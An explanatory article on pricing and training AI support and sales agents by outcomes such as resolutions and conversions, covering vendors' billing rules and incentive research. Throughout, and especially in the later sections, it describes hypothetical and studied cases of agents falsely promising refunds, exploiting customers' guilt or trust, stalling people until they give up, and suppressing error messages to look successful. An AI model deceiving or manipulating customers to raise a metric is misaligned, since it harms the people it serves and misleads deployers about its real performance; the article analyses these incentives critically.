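# Training and Pricing Customer-Service and Sales Agents by Business Outcomes

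## What it means to train or price an agent by business outcomes

An AI customer-service or sales agent is a program that uses a language model to answer customers' questions, look up orders, issue refunds and recommend products. Businesses have long judged human staff in these jobs by results such as closed tickets and completed sales, and they now judge the software the same way. Some also use these results to train the software or set its price. An outcome metric is a number calculated from what happens after the agent's messages, not from the quality of the messages.

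An outcome metric can give a reply a very different score than a reviewer would. Suppose a woman asks her broadband company's support agent why the company charged her card after she cancelled. The agent answers, warmly and clearly, that the charge will reverse itself within ten days. But the company's billing rules, which the agent can read, include no automatic reversals and require an employee to approve every refund. The woman closes the window and does not write again that week. A reviewer who checked the reply against the billing rules would give it one point out of five. A metric that counts resolutions (support conversations that the vendor's rule treats as solved without a human) would give it full marks, because she left and no employee had to step in.

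On a computer shop's website, a man asks whether the $1,900 laptop is worth the money for writing and email. The agent tells him that the $700 model does both equally well and that the more expensive one mostly adds a graphics chip he would never use. He thanks the agent, leaves to think about it and buys nothing. The reviewer gives the agent five out of five, but the conversation counts as a zero for conversion, the share of visitors or conversations that end in a purchase, a booking or a qualified lead.

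In ordinary traffic the two scores probably agree much more often than this, since a correct answer is usually what solves the problem. But the outcome metric alone doesn't show which conversations are the exceptions. The broadband customer may well come back angrier next month. Her return cancels the counted success only if it falls within the counting window, the period in which a later event can still undo an outcome.

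### How a score changes a model

A language model generates text one fragment at a time, according to probabilities that depend on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Developers turn the model into an agent by adding written instructions (the prompt), the company's documents, and tools for actions such as checking an order. They can then change the agent's behaviour by training, which alters the weights, or by editing the prompt, documents or tools.

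Reward is the number that training raises by changing the model's behaviour. In reinforcement learning the model writes several replies to the same message, some procedure assigns a reward to each, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that replies with above-average reward become more likely and the rest less likely. Then the cycle repeats, many thousands of times. The quantity that climbs is the expected reward,

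$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the conversation so far, $y$ for a reply, $\pi_\theta$ for the model's probabilities and $r$ for the reward. Anything the designers care about has to enter through $r$. Suppose $r$ is 1 when the customer leaves without needing a human and 0 otherwise, and suppose the model drafts four replies to the broadband question. Two honestly pass the case to the billing team and earn 0. Two promise the automatic refund and earn 1. The average is 0.5, so the update makes the false promise more likely. The billing rules play no part in the calculation.

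Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same conversation, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. A person or a second model often labels the replies, but the labels can also come from outcomes. A reply that came before a purchase is then labeled as preferred, and one that came before the customer left is labeled as rejected. This is difficult with real customers because each sees only one reply, so a developer has to pair similar conversations with different people or simulate the customer.

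### Vendor, deployer and customer

The vendor is the company that builds the agent and sells its use. The deployer is the business that buys the agent and uses it to talk with the public. The customer is the person who talks to the agent, although vendors often call the deployer the customer on their web pages.

Fin, one of the larger agents on the market, illustrates these roles. Its maker was founded as Intercom in 2011, renamed itself Fin in 2026 and became part of the software company Salesforce that September. Attio, which makes software for managing sales contacts, was among the first businesses to use Fin as a salesperson. Attio was the deployer, and the people who wrote in were the customers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Fin handled more than 1,600 incoming conversations for Attio, which yielded over 50 qualified leads, or roughly three per hundred conversations, and over 30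 sign-ups to a programme for startups.

Attio wanted all of those things. A resolution rate likewise tracks the deployer's staffing costs and, where the vendor bills by the resolution, the vendor's income. These metrics reflect the customer's interest in getting her money back, or in not overpaying for a laptop, only indirectly, when someone who got a bad answer does something that is counted, such as writing again or returning the product. Many people never do. A satisfaction survey measures the customer's interest more directly, but it captures how respondents feel at that moment, and the broadband customer would have been content on the day.

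Even the way an agent sorts people can serve the deployer's interest. SiliconANGLE noted that Fin can direct leads of lower value to the deployer towards self-service. This isn't sinister, and some of those people would rather serve themselves anyway. A reviewer's grade isn't neutral either, since it depends on who wrote the grading instructions, but those instructions can explicitly include the customer's interest, which a count of purchases cannot measure.

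### Training, selection and revenue

Business outcomes can shape an agent in three ways. They can serve as the reward in training, the test for choosing which version to keep, and the basis of the vendor's revenue.

Training is the most direct of these, but it is hard to observe from outside. In 2026 Intercom replaced Anthropic's general-purpose model Sonnet 4.0 with its own model, Apex, to write Fin's answers. *Announcing Fin Apex* credits Apex's improvement over Sonnet to training with evaluations built on billions of data points from past service conversations. At one large gaming company that uses Fin, the resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight. The announcement does not state what reward the training used, and the increase is compatible with resolution being either the reward or only a measure applied afterwards.

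Selection needs no training. In an A/B test, a company splits live traffic at random between two versions of the agent and keeps the one with the better results. The versions may run on different models or differ by one sentence in the prompt. *Backbase banking AI beats GPT-4.1 in live deployment* (Bacudo, 2026) summarises a similar live comparison published by the banking-software company Backbase. Over seven months and 3,297 interactions at a large US financial institution, the resolution rate of Backbase's own model was 7.1 percentage points higher than that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. If the traffic was split evenly and at random, the gap is at least four standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance. Backbase had trained its model to refuse when the evidence did not support an answer, so in this case caution went with a higher resolution rate.

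An agent can record more resolutions without solving more customers' problems. For example, one version of a support agent might end its answers with "Glad we could sort that out!" and another with "Did that fix it?" The cheerful ending may produce more resolutions because it discourages people from replying. A team that keeps the version with more resolutions can select for this effect without intending or noticing it. Teams can also run many such tests. TBPN Digest's *Eoghan McCabe on Intercom's AI agent Fin* (2025), a summary of an interview with the company's chief executive, attributes Fin's edge to more than 200 A/B tests and in-house tooling, not to improvements in the underlying model.

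Under outcome-based pricing, the deployer pays the vendor for each counted outcome, whereas older contracts charge per seat (one employee's access to the software), per message or per token (a fragment of text that the model processes). *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that Intercom charged $0.99 per resolution for its agent Fin, even though it initially expected each one to cost it $1.21. At that price, a thousand conversations bring the vendor about $673 when the agent resolves 68% of them and about $743 when it resolves 75%, though the gaming company's actual contract may differ. This revenue is not used in training. It affects the agent through people's decisions about which faults to fix first, how readily the default settings hand a conversation to a human, and which experiments to run. Intercom has said the arrangement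 aligns its incentives with those of the businesses that pay it, but that description does not mention those businesses' customers.

Business outcomes can shape an agent even if nobody trained it on them. A vendor may truthfully tell a deployer that it never trained its model on resolution counts, even though for two years it has released only prompt versions that beat the alternatives on resolution rate. A deployer who wants to know what has shaped the agent should also ask which metric the vendor uses to choose releases and which it uses for billing.

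Reinforcement learning can find wording that no one on the team would have written, whereas an A/B test only chooses among existing versions, so training is probably the stronger pressure on an agent's behavior where a vendor uses it. Selection by A/B test is much easier to set up, though, because a deployer with no machine-learning staff can do it by rewriting a prompt and watching a dashboard.

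### Steering, deception and manipulation

Some ways of raising a metric don't involve persuading the customer. For example, if the broadband company lets its agent issue refunds, more conversations will end well.

Steering means raising the metric by influencing what the customer believes or chooses, honestly or not. Suppose the man in the laptop shop mentions that he works on long train journeys. The agent correctly tells him that the more expensive laptop runs twice as long on a charge, and he buys it. This counts as steering even though the agent was honest and the man may be glad of the advice.

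Deception is steering by causing a belief that the agent has reason to treat as false. The promise of an automatic refund is an example, because the billing rules in the agent's own documents contradict it. A reviewer can apply this definition by checking what information the agent had, without settling whether a language model has intentions. If the company had uploaded an outdated rulebook that promised automatic refunds, the same reply would be an error but not deception, and the fault would lie with whoever maintains the documents. An agent can also deceive by omission. Suppose a customer asks about using a laptop for travel, and the agent praises the screen but doesn't mention that the battery lasts two hours. The agent has deceived him if he leaves thinking that the laptop suits his journeys.

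Manipulation is steering a customer by exploiting a weakness in their judgement, such as misplaced trust or a false sense of urgency. It does not require a false statement. Suppose a father is buying a laptop for a daughter who is leaving home, and he lets slip that he feels guilty about how little he has seen her. When he hesitates over the price, the agent brings up how much she will be on her own this year. The remark may be true, but it exploits his guilt and gives him no information about the laptop. Manipulation and deception often overlap. For example, an agent that warns of "only two left" when the stock database lists three hundred is deceiving the customer to rush them.

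None of this makes persuasion itself improper. Customers know less about the goods than the seller does, and they partly want to be told which product fits, what it costs over three years and whether their worry about it is justified. According to SiliconANGLE, Fin's sales role includes explaining prices and handling objections. A sales agent barred from influencing anyone's choice would be useless to both the customer and the deployer. Honest persuasion relies on true and relevant reasons, and a fair rough test is whether it would still work if the customer could see all the information the agent had, including why it chose those words. The battery argument passes this test and the remark about the daughter very likely fails it, but a rise in conversion would look the same in either case.

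### Adoption in late 2026

In April 2026 Fin had more than 8,000 deployers and over two million resolutions a week, by the company's figures in SiliconANGLE's report. Salesforce (2026) put Fin's average resolution rate at 76% when it completed its purchase of the company, and Dina's *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal* (2026) reports that the deal was worth $3.6 billion. On November 12, 2026 the help-desk software company Zendesk announced an "Outcome AI Platform" with unlimited seats, under which the deployer sets a budget and pays for eligible issues resolved and work completed; Zendesk itself evaluates each outcome. OpenAI is also trying outcome-based pricing. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* described offers, first reported in August 2026, that let some major clients pay only when the AI completes tasks such as support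 conversations. A Chinese news report, 界面's *OpenAI拟拓展芯片设计等垂直行业，并下调部分模型价格* (2026), says that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that the company was testing charges based on actual results. Outcome-based pricing is growing among AI vendors, but only a minority use it. ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), an investment firm's survey of more than 300 executives at software companies building AI products, found it at 23% of companies, up from 18% six months earlier; SaaStr, a publication for software businesses, gives 2% for ICONIQ's survey in the second quarter of 2025. These figures cover AI products of every sort, and customer support ranked only sixth among the uses that the companies were targeting, as SaaStr (2026) noted, so the share among support and sales vendors could be quite different. Companies also combine 1.7 pricing models on average, so a firm within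 the 23% may still earn most of its money from subscriptions. The consultancy Bain expects outcome-based pricing to stay fairly narrow for several years, because many vendors find the deals slow to negotiate and hard to bill at scale. It estimates that about four in five vendors introducing AI pricing sell a fixed amount of prepaid capacity.

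## How vendors count a resolution, a qualified lead or a sale

Every vendor that charges per resolution needs a rule for deciding when one has happened. The rules differ mostly on whether a conversation counts as resolved when the customer gets an answer and then stops replying, since the answer may have worked or the customer may have given up.

### When silence counts as success

Fin counts a confirmed resolution when the customer writes something like "Ok thanks" or "That helped" after the agent's last answer. It counts an assumed resolution when the customer leaves after that answer without asking for more help. Either one costs the deployer $0.99, according to Sher's help page *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, and Fin charges at most once per conversation. Fin's pricing page for deployers that use another company's help-desk software adds a time limit, counting silence as an assumed resolution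 24 hours after the last answer. Those deployers pay $49 a month, which covers their first 50 resolutions.

Fin counts a resolution after 24 hours of silence from the customer. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Fin deducts the resolution, even in a later billing period. The published rule states no time limit for this deduction. Under that rule, the resolution still counts if the customer starts a new conversation or telephones instead.

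Fin does not charge when it asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies, because its last message wasn't an answer. It does charge when a frustrated customer reads a useless answer and leaves, a case that both help pages cover in their FAQs. If Fin detects the frustration and escalates, the conversation is free, so Sher advises deployers to set up escalation rules. These rules help when customers express frustration in writing, but Fin can't detect it when someone closes the window without replying.

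Sher also describes a case where a customer asks for a human, a setting makes Fin collect some information first, and the customer stops replying. Fin marks this conversation as resolved and charges for it, although Sher writes elsewhere on the page that Fin never charges when a customer explicitly asks for a human. A deployer who uses that setting should ask which statement applies.

Zendesk waits longer, until the customer has gone 72 hours without following up, and then has a language model read the conversation and judge whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. Zendesk bills for conversations that pass, which it calls verified resolutions, but not for those that fail, which it calls contained resolutions. The software company Atlassian also requires a language model to judge the request resolved, along with a complete answer and no handoff (*About customer service agent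 resolutions*). A language model can catch an evasive or irrelevant answer that a timer would miss. But Zendesk's model evaluates the text of the conversation, and the broadband agent's false promise of an automatic refund reads like a complete answer. To fail that conversation, the model would need the billing rules or a record showing that no refund arrived.

Zendesk's reported resolution rate is no longer the rate it bills for. With $V$ for verified resolutions, $C$ for contained ones and $N$ for all the agent's conversations, including escalations and small talk, Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) gives the change of May 18, 2026 as

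$$\frac{V}{N}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{V+C}{N}$$

The same agent's new rate is always equal to or higher than its old one. Zendesk applied the new categories to up to two years of past conversations, so its dashboard stays consistent, but comparing it with a report saved before the change will make the agent seem to have improved.

In November 2026 Zendesk added an optional plan called Unlimited and kept its older plans on sale, as Tutova (2026) reports in *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service*. The older plans keep the 72-hour rule and charge $1.50 per resolution if the deployer commits to a quantity in advance and $2 otherwise. Unlimited, which is in early access, starts at $0.99 for a "conversational outcome" and $0.15 for an "operational" one (a back-office task that the AI completes). A conversational outcome is an issue resolved by the AI, an employee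 or both, so Zendesk can charge for it even when the agent hands the conversation over. A deployer who chooses Unlimited should ask whether Zendesk's own evaluation of each outcome still includes the 72-hour wait.

Salesforce's Help Agent, on sale since July 2026, has a much shorter wait. Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* gives the formal rule, as provided by Prasad Raje, a senior product executive at Salesforce. A conversation counts as resolved if it has at least two turns, the customer's final feedback is not explicitly negative, and it ends either without an escalation or with explicitly positive final feedback. If the customer says nothing more, the conversation counts as resolved after two hours in messaging or ten minutes on a voice call, and Salesforce bills $2. The rule as Raje gave it has no exception for silence after a clarifying question, so that conversation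 may also cost $2.

In its launch announcement, Salesforce promised not to charge for a customer who "walks away unhappy". Under the formal rule, it forgoes the charge only if the customer expresses unhappiness or asks for a human. When Martin asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje answered that Salesforce cannot see why a customer closed the tab or what happened next. In a dispute, Salesforce can supply full transcripts to show that it applied the rule correctly, but they don't establish whether the customer's problem was solved.

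HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, charges $0.50 per resolution. According to its current help page, the agent must have shared a source, such as a help article, or performed an action, such as a password reset, and no "qualifying handoff" to a human may follow within 72 hours of the customer's last response. In an earlier version, the 72 hours ran from the last message and any handoff disqualified the conversation. Because both versions test whether a handoff took place, a conversation would appear to count even if the customer replied that the article was no use and then gave up.

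### Qualified leads and sales

Under Fin's rules, a qualified lead is a prospect whom the agent has matched to the deployer's criteria and routed accordingly. Sher lists the price as $9.99. If Fin disqualifies a prospect for not meeting the criteria, the deployer pays $0.99. The higher fee applies whether Fin books a call with the sales team, starts a trial or sends the prospect to set up the product alone. The deployer owes it even if nobody attends the call or buys anything.

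The deployer writes the criteria, but Fin judges whether a prospect's answers meet them, and its maker earns ten times as much if Fin decides that they do. HubSpot's customer agent counts a resolution whether it marks a lead as qualified, partially qualified or not qualified, so HubSpot earns the same in each case. In its April 2026 price change, HubSpot announced that a separate prospecting agent would cost $1 per lead recommended for outreach.

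None of these list prices depends on a purchase. If a shopper asks for running shoes under $100 and Fin recommends some, that counts as one resolution and costs $0.99, whether or not the shopper buys them. Some contracts do base payment on an upsell or a prevented cancellation, according to CX Network's *Salesforce launches pay-per-resolution agent*. Some vendors negotiate their definitions privately. *Outcome-Based Pricing Models* (Mitchell, 2026) lists Sierra and Decagon among those that publish no standard definition or price list.

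| Event | Does it count? | What may really have happened |
|---|---|---|
| The customer writes "Ok thanks" to Fin | Yes, confirmed, $0.99 | The answer worked, or the customer believes a wrong answer |
| The customer is silent for 24 hours after Fin's answer | Yes, assumed, $0.99 | The answer worked, or the customer gave up or telephoned |
| A frustrated customer leaves Fin without asking for more help | Yes, $0.99, unless Fin detects the frustration and escalates | The problem remains |
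| The customer returns to the same Fin conversation for more help | No, Fin deducts the charge | The answer failed, or the customer has a new question |
| The customer ignores Fin's clarifying question | No | The customer lost patience or found the answer elsewhere |
| Zendesk's customer is quiet for 72 hours and the AI check passes | Yes, $1.50 or $2 on the older plans | The problem is gone, or a false answer read well |
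| Zendesk's customer is quiet for 72 hours and the AI check fails | Not on the bill, but in the reported rate | The problem remains, or a good answer read badly |
| Salesforce's customer is silent for two hours, or ten minutes by voice | Yes, $2 | The answer worked, or the call dropped, or the customer went to a competitor |
| HubSpot's agent shares an article and no qualifying handoff follows in 72 hours | Yes, $0.50 | The article helped, or the customer never read it |
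| Fin matches a prospect to the criteria and routes them | Yes, $9.99 | The prospect buys, or never turns up for the call |
| Fin disqualifies a prospect | Yes, $0.99 | The prospect was a poor fit, or a good one who answered a question badly |

### A worked example

In a hypothetical month, an agent on Fin's list price handles 1,000 conversations. In 350, the customer confirms that the answer helped. In 300, the customer goes silent after an answer, and 90 of them still have their problem. Another 50 customers go silent after a clarifying question, and the remaining 300 conversations escalate.

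Fin counts both confirmed and assumed resolutions, so its reported resolution rate is 650 out of 1,000, or 65%. If every confirmation is correct, the agent solved 350 + 210 = 560 problems, a true rate of 56%. The bill is 650 × $0.99 = $643.50, of which 90 × $0.99 = $89.10 pays for problems that nobody solved. Each solved problem costs the deployer about $1.15.

Listing those 90 customers as resolved on the dashboard is probably a bigger problem than the $89.10, because it leaves employees no reason to contact them. The deployer can't tell them from the other 210 without asking customers or checking their accounts.

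Now suppose that a language model checks the 300 silent conversations, as Zendesk's does, and rejects half of the 90 unsolved ones and one in ten of the 210 solved ones. That leaves 350 + 45 + 189 = 584 billable resolutions, or 58.4%. This is much closer to the true 56%, partly because the two kinds of error offset each other. Under Zendesk's current formula, the dashboard would still show at least 65%, because the reported rate includes the 66 rejected conversations.

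A vendor that counts more strictly doesn't necessarily charge less. At Zendesk's committed price of $1.50 per resolution, those 584 resolutions cost $876. If HubSpot and Salesforce each counted the original 650, HubSpot would charge $325 and Salesforce $1,300.

### Deployers' complaints and Intercom's replies

Some deployers have objected publicly to how Intercom counts Fin's resolutions. In January 2025, a user whose company makes photography equipment for museums and theme parks started a long discussion on Intercom's forum, *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (bosbeest, 2025). When equipment fails, the venue's staff have visitors waiting, so the company's employees would step in at once if Fin gave a wrong answer. Intercom then billed the conversation as Fin's resolution because the customer had not yet asked for a human. During a server outage, the user wrote, each reply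 that told a customer about the fault cost about a dollar.

According to bosbeest, Intercom designed the rule this way to stop deployers from cheating. Otherwise, an employee could step in after every correct answer, before the customer had time to confirm it, and the deployer would never pay. The worry is reasonable, but the rule gives an honest deployer a reason to let a customer work through bad instructions before an employee steps in. Another forum member, Peter Moriarty, suggested that Intercom waive the charge when employees step in, and that it investigate only the accounts where this happens unusually often.

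Intercom's support engineers first recommended better documentation and more detailed instructions for Fin, then suggested displaying an outage banner or switching Fin off during a fault. In May 2025 one of them, Paul Byrne, agreed that stepping in to help a customer was good judgement and shouldn't be penalised, and he passed the complaint on internally. At an event on May 21 the company announced that a reply from an employee would cancel the charge. It then retracted this and apologised for describing the billing wrongly (bosbeest, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, 2025). According to Sher's current page, Fin still charges when an employee takes over or closes the conversation after Fin's answer, unless the customer has asked for more help or Fin has escalated.

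According to the second discussion, Fin took part in 40 of the company's tickets over four weeks and marked 16 as resolved, but bosbeest judged that it had not solved 9 of the 16. That leaves 7 real resolutions, or 17.5% of the tickets rather than the reported 40% (the post gives 12.5%, which seems to be a slip). The sample is small and comes from one annoyed deployer with unusually varied equipment, so it can't indicate Fin's typical error rate. It does suggest that the share of counted resolutions that are false can be far larger than the 14% in the invented example.

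### Choices for whoever writes the contract

If vendors billed only for confirmed resolutions, deployers would not pay for customers who gave up, but few satisfied customers bother to confirm. In bosbeest's first discussion, one deployer reported that confirmed resolutions rose from 15% to almost 30% after Fin began to draw on the company's past conversations, and presented this as a great improvement. Salesforce now puts Fin's average resolution rate at 76%, so unless confirmations have become far more common since 2025, most of its resolutions are probably inferred from the customer's silence. In the worked example, a vendor that billed only for the 350 confirmed resolutions would have to charge $1.84 for each to earn the same $643.50, and would not be paid for 210 problems it had solved.

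The vendor would also gain by pressing customers for a thank-you. The number of confirmations depends on the design of the chat window too, and Intercom's support team told bosbeest in 2025 that it was phasing out the "That helped" button. A confirmation, like a satisfaction survey, reflects only what the customer believed that day. A sensible compromise is to bill for both confirmed and assumed resolutions but report them separately, so that the deployer at least knows how much of the resolution rate comes from customers who didn't reply.

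A short counting window gives results sooner but can miss failures that take time to appear. With a window of a day or less, the vendor can invoice promptly and a team can compare two versions of the agent within a week. An unrelated question is also less likely to cancel a good resolution. But the broadband agent promised a refund within ten days, so a customer who trusted it would not complain until after every fixed wait in the table had passed. Mitchell notes that many contact centres treat a case as resolved only if the customer doesn't call back within 30 days, which would catch this failure.

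A long window makes little difference if the contract counts only returns to the same conversation. Customers who give up on a chat often phone or email instead. Fin deducts a resolution only when the customer returns to the original conversation. Zendesk's rules from before May 2026 counted one person's visits through different channels, browsers or devices as separate interactions. At SparrowDesk, a smaller vendor, a customer who returns after 24 hours starts a new conversation, and the earlier charge stands.

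Counting repeat contacts through any channel is fairer to the deployer but harder to do. Someone has to link a phone number to an email address and an anonymous chat, and decide whether the second contact concerns the same problem. The vendor may have no access to the deployer's phone records, so it would have to trust the deployer to report what it owes. A rule that covers only a single conversation is easy for both sides to check, but its errors mostly favour the vendor because it misses every customer who came back some other way.

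Sales contracts raise a similar question about whether to count returned goods. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one version of a shop's agent sells 100 laptops, of which customers return 5, while another sells 110, of which customers return 20. The second version has higher gross sales, 110 to 100, but the first has higher sales net of returns, 95 to 90. Gross sales are available the same day, and they don't penalise the vendor for returns caused by a courier dropping a parcel or the shop shipping the wrong model. Net sales aren't final until the return period ends, but they exclude purchases that customers return. Both measures still count laptops that customers regret buying but keep.

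## Why an outcome reward can pay for steering the customer

A count of resolutions or sales records what customers did, but not why. A support agent can get a customer to stop asking for help by solving her problem, by falsely convincing her that it is solved, or by wearing her down. A sales agent can raise conversion by finding a product that fits the customer better or giving him true information he lacked, but also by giving him false information or pressing him to buy before he has thought it over. If the reward depends only on the customer's reaction, the agent earns the same amount whichever method it uses.

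Businesses were wearing customers down long before they had AI agents. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) models a call centre whose first-level staff can offer only limited compensation, so customers who want more must take the trouble to reach a manager. Some customers with smaller or false complaints give up, and the firm can earn more than it would without the tiers. A summary for general readers, *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), describes an Indian call centre whose first-level staff could not give refunds and told callers who insisted to ring the US headquarters in business hours. An AI agent can end up doing something similar without anyone designing it to. Under a rule like Fin's, which counts silence after an answer as a resolution, an agent that keeps rephrasing the same help article gets credit whenever a customer tires of it and stops replying.

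A customer's silence is hard to interpret, even in retrospect. Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers*, studied customers who typed their problem while queueing for a human and then never replied to the employee who answered. As far as the researchers know, all companies record these customers as served. Such cases made up between 3% and 70% of conversations at 17 companies, and 22% on average. At one US telecommunications company, a text classifier classified about 52% of these customers as having left before anyone helped them. These percentages don't carry over to AI agents, which answer at once, but it can still be unclear whether a silent customer was helped or gave up.

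### A hard case in numbers

Suppose a broadband customer writes that her connection drops every evening, and the agent's documents don't cover her router. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it gives her an answer and she doesn't write back. It gets 0 if it escalates, or if it asks a clarifying question and she doesn't write back. All the figures in this example are invented.

If the agent escalates, it scores 0, however well the employee then handles the problem. If it asks which lights are on, 30% of customers leave at that point. It solves the problem for half of those who stay and escalates the rest, so it scores 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The agent can also tell her confidently that a factory reset will stop the drops. That is right 20% of the time. Of the customers who get a correct answer, 95% leave quietly, and so do 50% of those who get a wrong one, perhaps because they won't know until the evening.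 The confident answer scores

$$0.2\times0.95+0.8\times0.5=0.19+0.40=0.59$$

Out of a hundred such customers, asking the question solves the problem for 35 and giving the confident answer solves it for 20. Training on this reward still favours the confident answer, because about two-thirds of that answer's score comes from customers whose connection will drop again that night.

Now suppose that 60% of these quietly misled customers return within the counting window and the vendor deducts them. The deduction is 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.24, which lowers the reward for the confident answer to 0.35, the same as for the question. Training then favors neither reply, although asking the question still solves 15 more problems per hundred. Training favors the question only if the vendor deducts more than 60% of the misled customers.

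The result also depends on whether the rule counts the 30% who ignore the question as successes. If it did, as Salesforce's formal rule may, the question would score 0.65, higher than the confident answer. But nearly half of that score would come from driving customers away, and the agent could raise it by making its questions more tedious.

In general, let $p$ be the probability that the confident answer is right, $a$ and $b$ the shares of customers who leave quietly after a right and a wrong answer, $k$ the share of quietly misled customers whose return the vendor deducts, and $h$ the score of the best honest alternative. Bluffing pays when

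$$p\,a+(1-p)\,b\,(1-k)>h$$

The left-hand side also shows which improvements the reward encourages. With no deductions, making the agent right one percentage point more often adds 0.45 points to the score in the hard case, while making its wrong answers one point more convincing adds 0.8. For a question that the agent gets right 90% of the time, accuracy still adds 0.45 but convincingness adds only 0.1. The reward therefore encourages persuasion most on the questions that the agent can't answer. Deducting 60% of the misled customers makes accuracy worth more than convincingness in the hard case, at 0.75 points compared with 0.32.

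It is probably also easier to train a model to be convincing than to solve the customer's problem. A model can learn a more reassuring tone from the reward alone, but it can't learn how an undocumented router behaves until someone documents it.

### Misleading only some customers

An agent doesn't have to treat everyone alike. Suppose that misleading a customer raises the expected reward by 0.5 for the 2% who are unusually trusting and lowers it by 0.2 for everyone else, because they notice and demand a human. If the agent misleads everyone, the average changes by

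$$0.02\times0.5-0.98\times0.2=-0.186$$

If the agent misleads only the trusting 2%, the average reward rises by 0.01. Training would therefore slightly favor misleading that group, even though it would select against misleading everyone.

That gain might move the resolution rate on a dashboard from 65% to 66%. A team would need roughly 35,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase in an A/B test, and would take it for good news if they did. Complaints might not reveal the problem either, since 98% of customers got honest answers and the other 2% tend to believe what the agent tells them.

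The agent has to recognise trusting customers, but not perfectly. With these numbers, it gains from misleading any group in which more than two in seven customers are trusting. Because only 2% of all customers are, it still needs a strong cue, one about twenty times as common among trusting customers as among the rest. A single phrase might not be enough, but customers reveal a lot in a conversation, such as that they are hopeless with computers or feel guilty about a daughter who is leaving home.

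Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will score its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A model that learns from its own users can tailor its tricks to each person, and models learned to do this in the paper's simulated training runs.

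An agent could likewise learn to stall the customers who give up soonest. According to *Why is customer service so bad?*, surveys and studies suggest that women, African Americans and Latinos may face greater hassle when they deal with customer service. The agent could therefore end up stalling some groups more than others, even though nobody chose to target them.

### Incentives in causal diagrams

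*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents a formal way to check whether a reward gives a system an incentive to influence people. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special nodes mark the system's decision and its reward. Its main example of influence is a recommender that chooses posts to get clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system may gain by making people more emotional and their clicks easier to predict.

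In a support agent's diagram, the reply affects what the customer believes, her belief affects whether she leaves quietly, and her leaving determines the reward. Write $B$ for her belief, $U$ for the reward and $x$ for the conversation so far. Let $B_d$ be the belief she would hold after some other reply $d$. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on her belief if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{B_d}\mid x]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid x]$$

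for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, meaning every way of choosing replies that earns the highest expected reward. The left side keeps the agent's actual reply but swaps in the belief that $d$ would have produced. In the router example with no deductions, the best-paid reply is the confident one. Suppose the customer received it but was left with the doubt she would feel after an honest "I'm not sure". Fewer customers would then leave quietly and the expected reward would fall, so the incentive exists.

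Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the reward. If either half of the path is missing, the decision can't change the reward by way of that variable. A deployer can apply this test without knowing any probabilities, because it requires only the arrows. But the test doesn't show how strong an incentive is. It also doesn't separate honest influence from deception, because a correct explanation also earns its reward by changing what the customer believes. Whether the truth or a bluff earns more reward depends on numbers like those in the router example.

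Incentive differs from intention, which *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines separately, although an agent can intend an outcome only where the same kind of path exists as for an incentive. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats incentive as one aspect of manipulation, alongside intent, covertness and harm, and adds that systems that can influence people with little effort will often have incentives to do so. Conversation seems to be an easy way to influence people. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which agents with hidden incentives measurably shifted users' beliefs, at least for a short time, during everyday advice chats.

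### Customers who see only part of what happened

The broadband customer from the first example could read the agent's promise of a refund but not the billing rules. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what a model learns from people in her position. Let $G(s)$ be the true value to the person of a course of events $s$, and $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ the value they would expect after seeing only part of it. Training on their feedback raises $G_{\text{obs}}$, and the person overestimates the result by

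$$E^{+}(s)=\max\big(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)\big)$$

In the paper, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has both a higher average overestimate and a higher apparent value than a reference policy. It shows *overjustification* if it gives up real value to stop people underestimating its work, as an agent would if it made a customer read a long log of every check it had run. The main theorem covers policies that look best to the evaluator but are not really best. Compared with any policy that really is best but does not look best, such a policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

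The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations and that the person compares outcomes in a fairly orderly way. It concerns stated preferences, so applying it to customers who just close the chat window takes an extra step, which seems small if whether they leave depends on how well they think things went.

In one of the paper's examples, which closely parallels customer service, an assistant installs software and can suppress the error message when an installation fails. Whether training teaches it to do so depends on how suspicious the evaluator is of a log with no errors. Above a certain level of suspicion, suppressing the message no longer increases the reward. Similarly, customers who had learned to distrust an agent's "all sorted" would lower $b$ in the router example, but they would also doubt the agent when it was right.

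### Customers whose preferences change

An agent can also change what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a user whose state of mind $\phi_t$ (beliefs, preferences and emotions) can change at every step and who judges each step from that state. A system that learns from these running judgements maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\phi_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

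where $s_t$ is the situation, $a_t$ the system's action and $H$ the number of steps that count. The objective creates an incentive to influence the user if every optimal policy makes $\phi_t$ develop differently from how it would have developed had the system done nothing.

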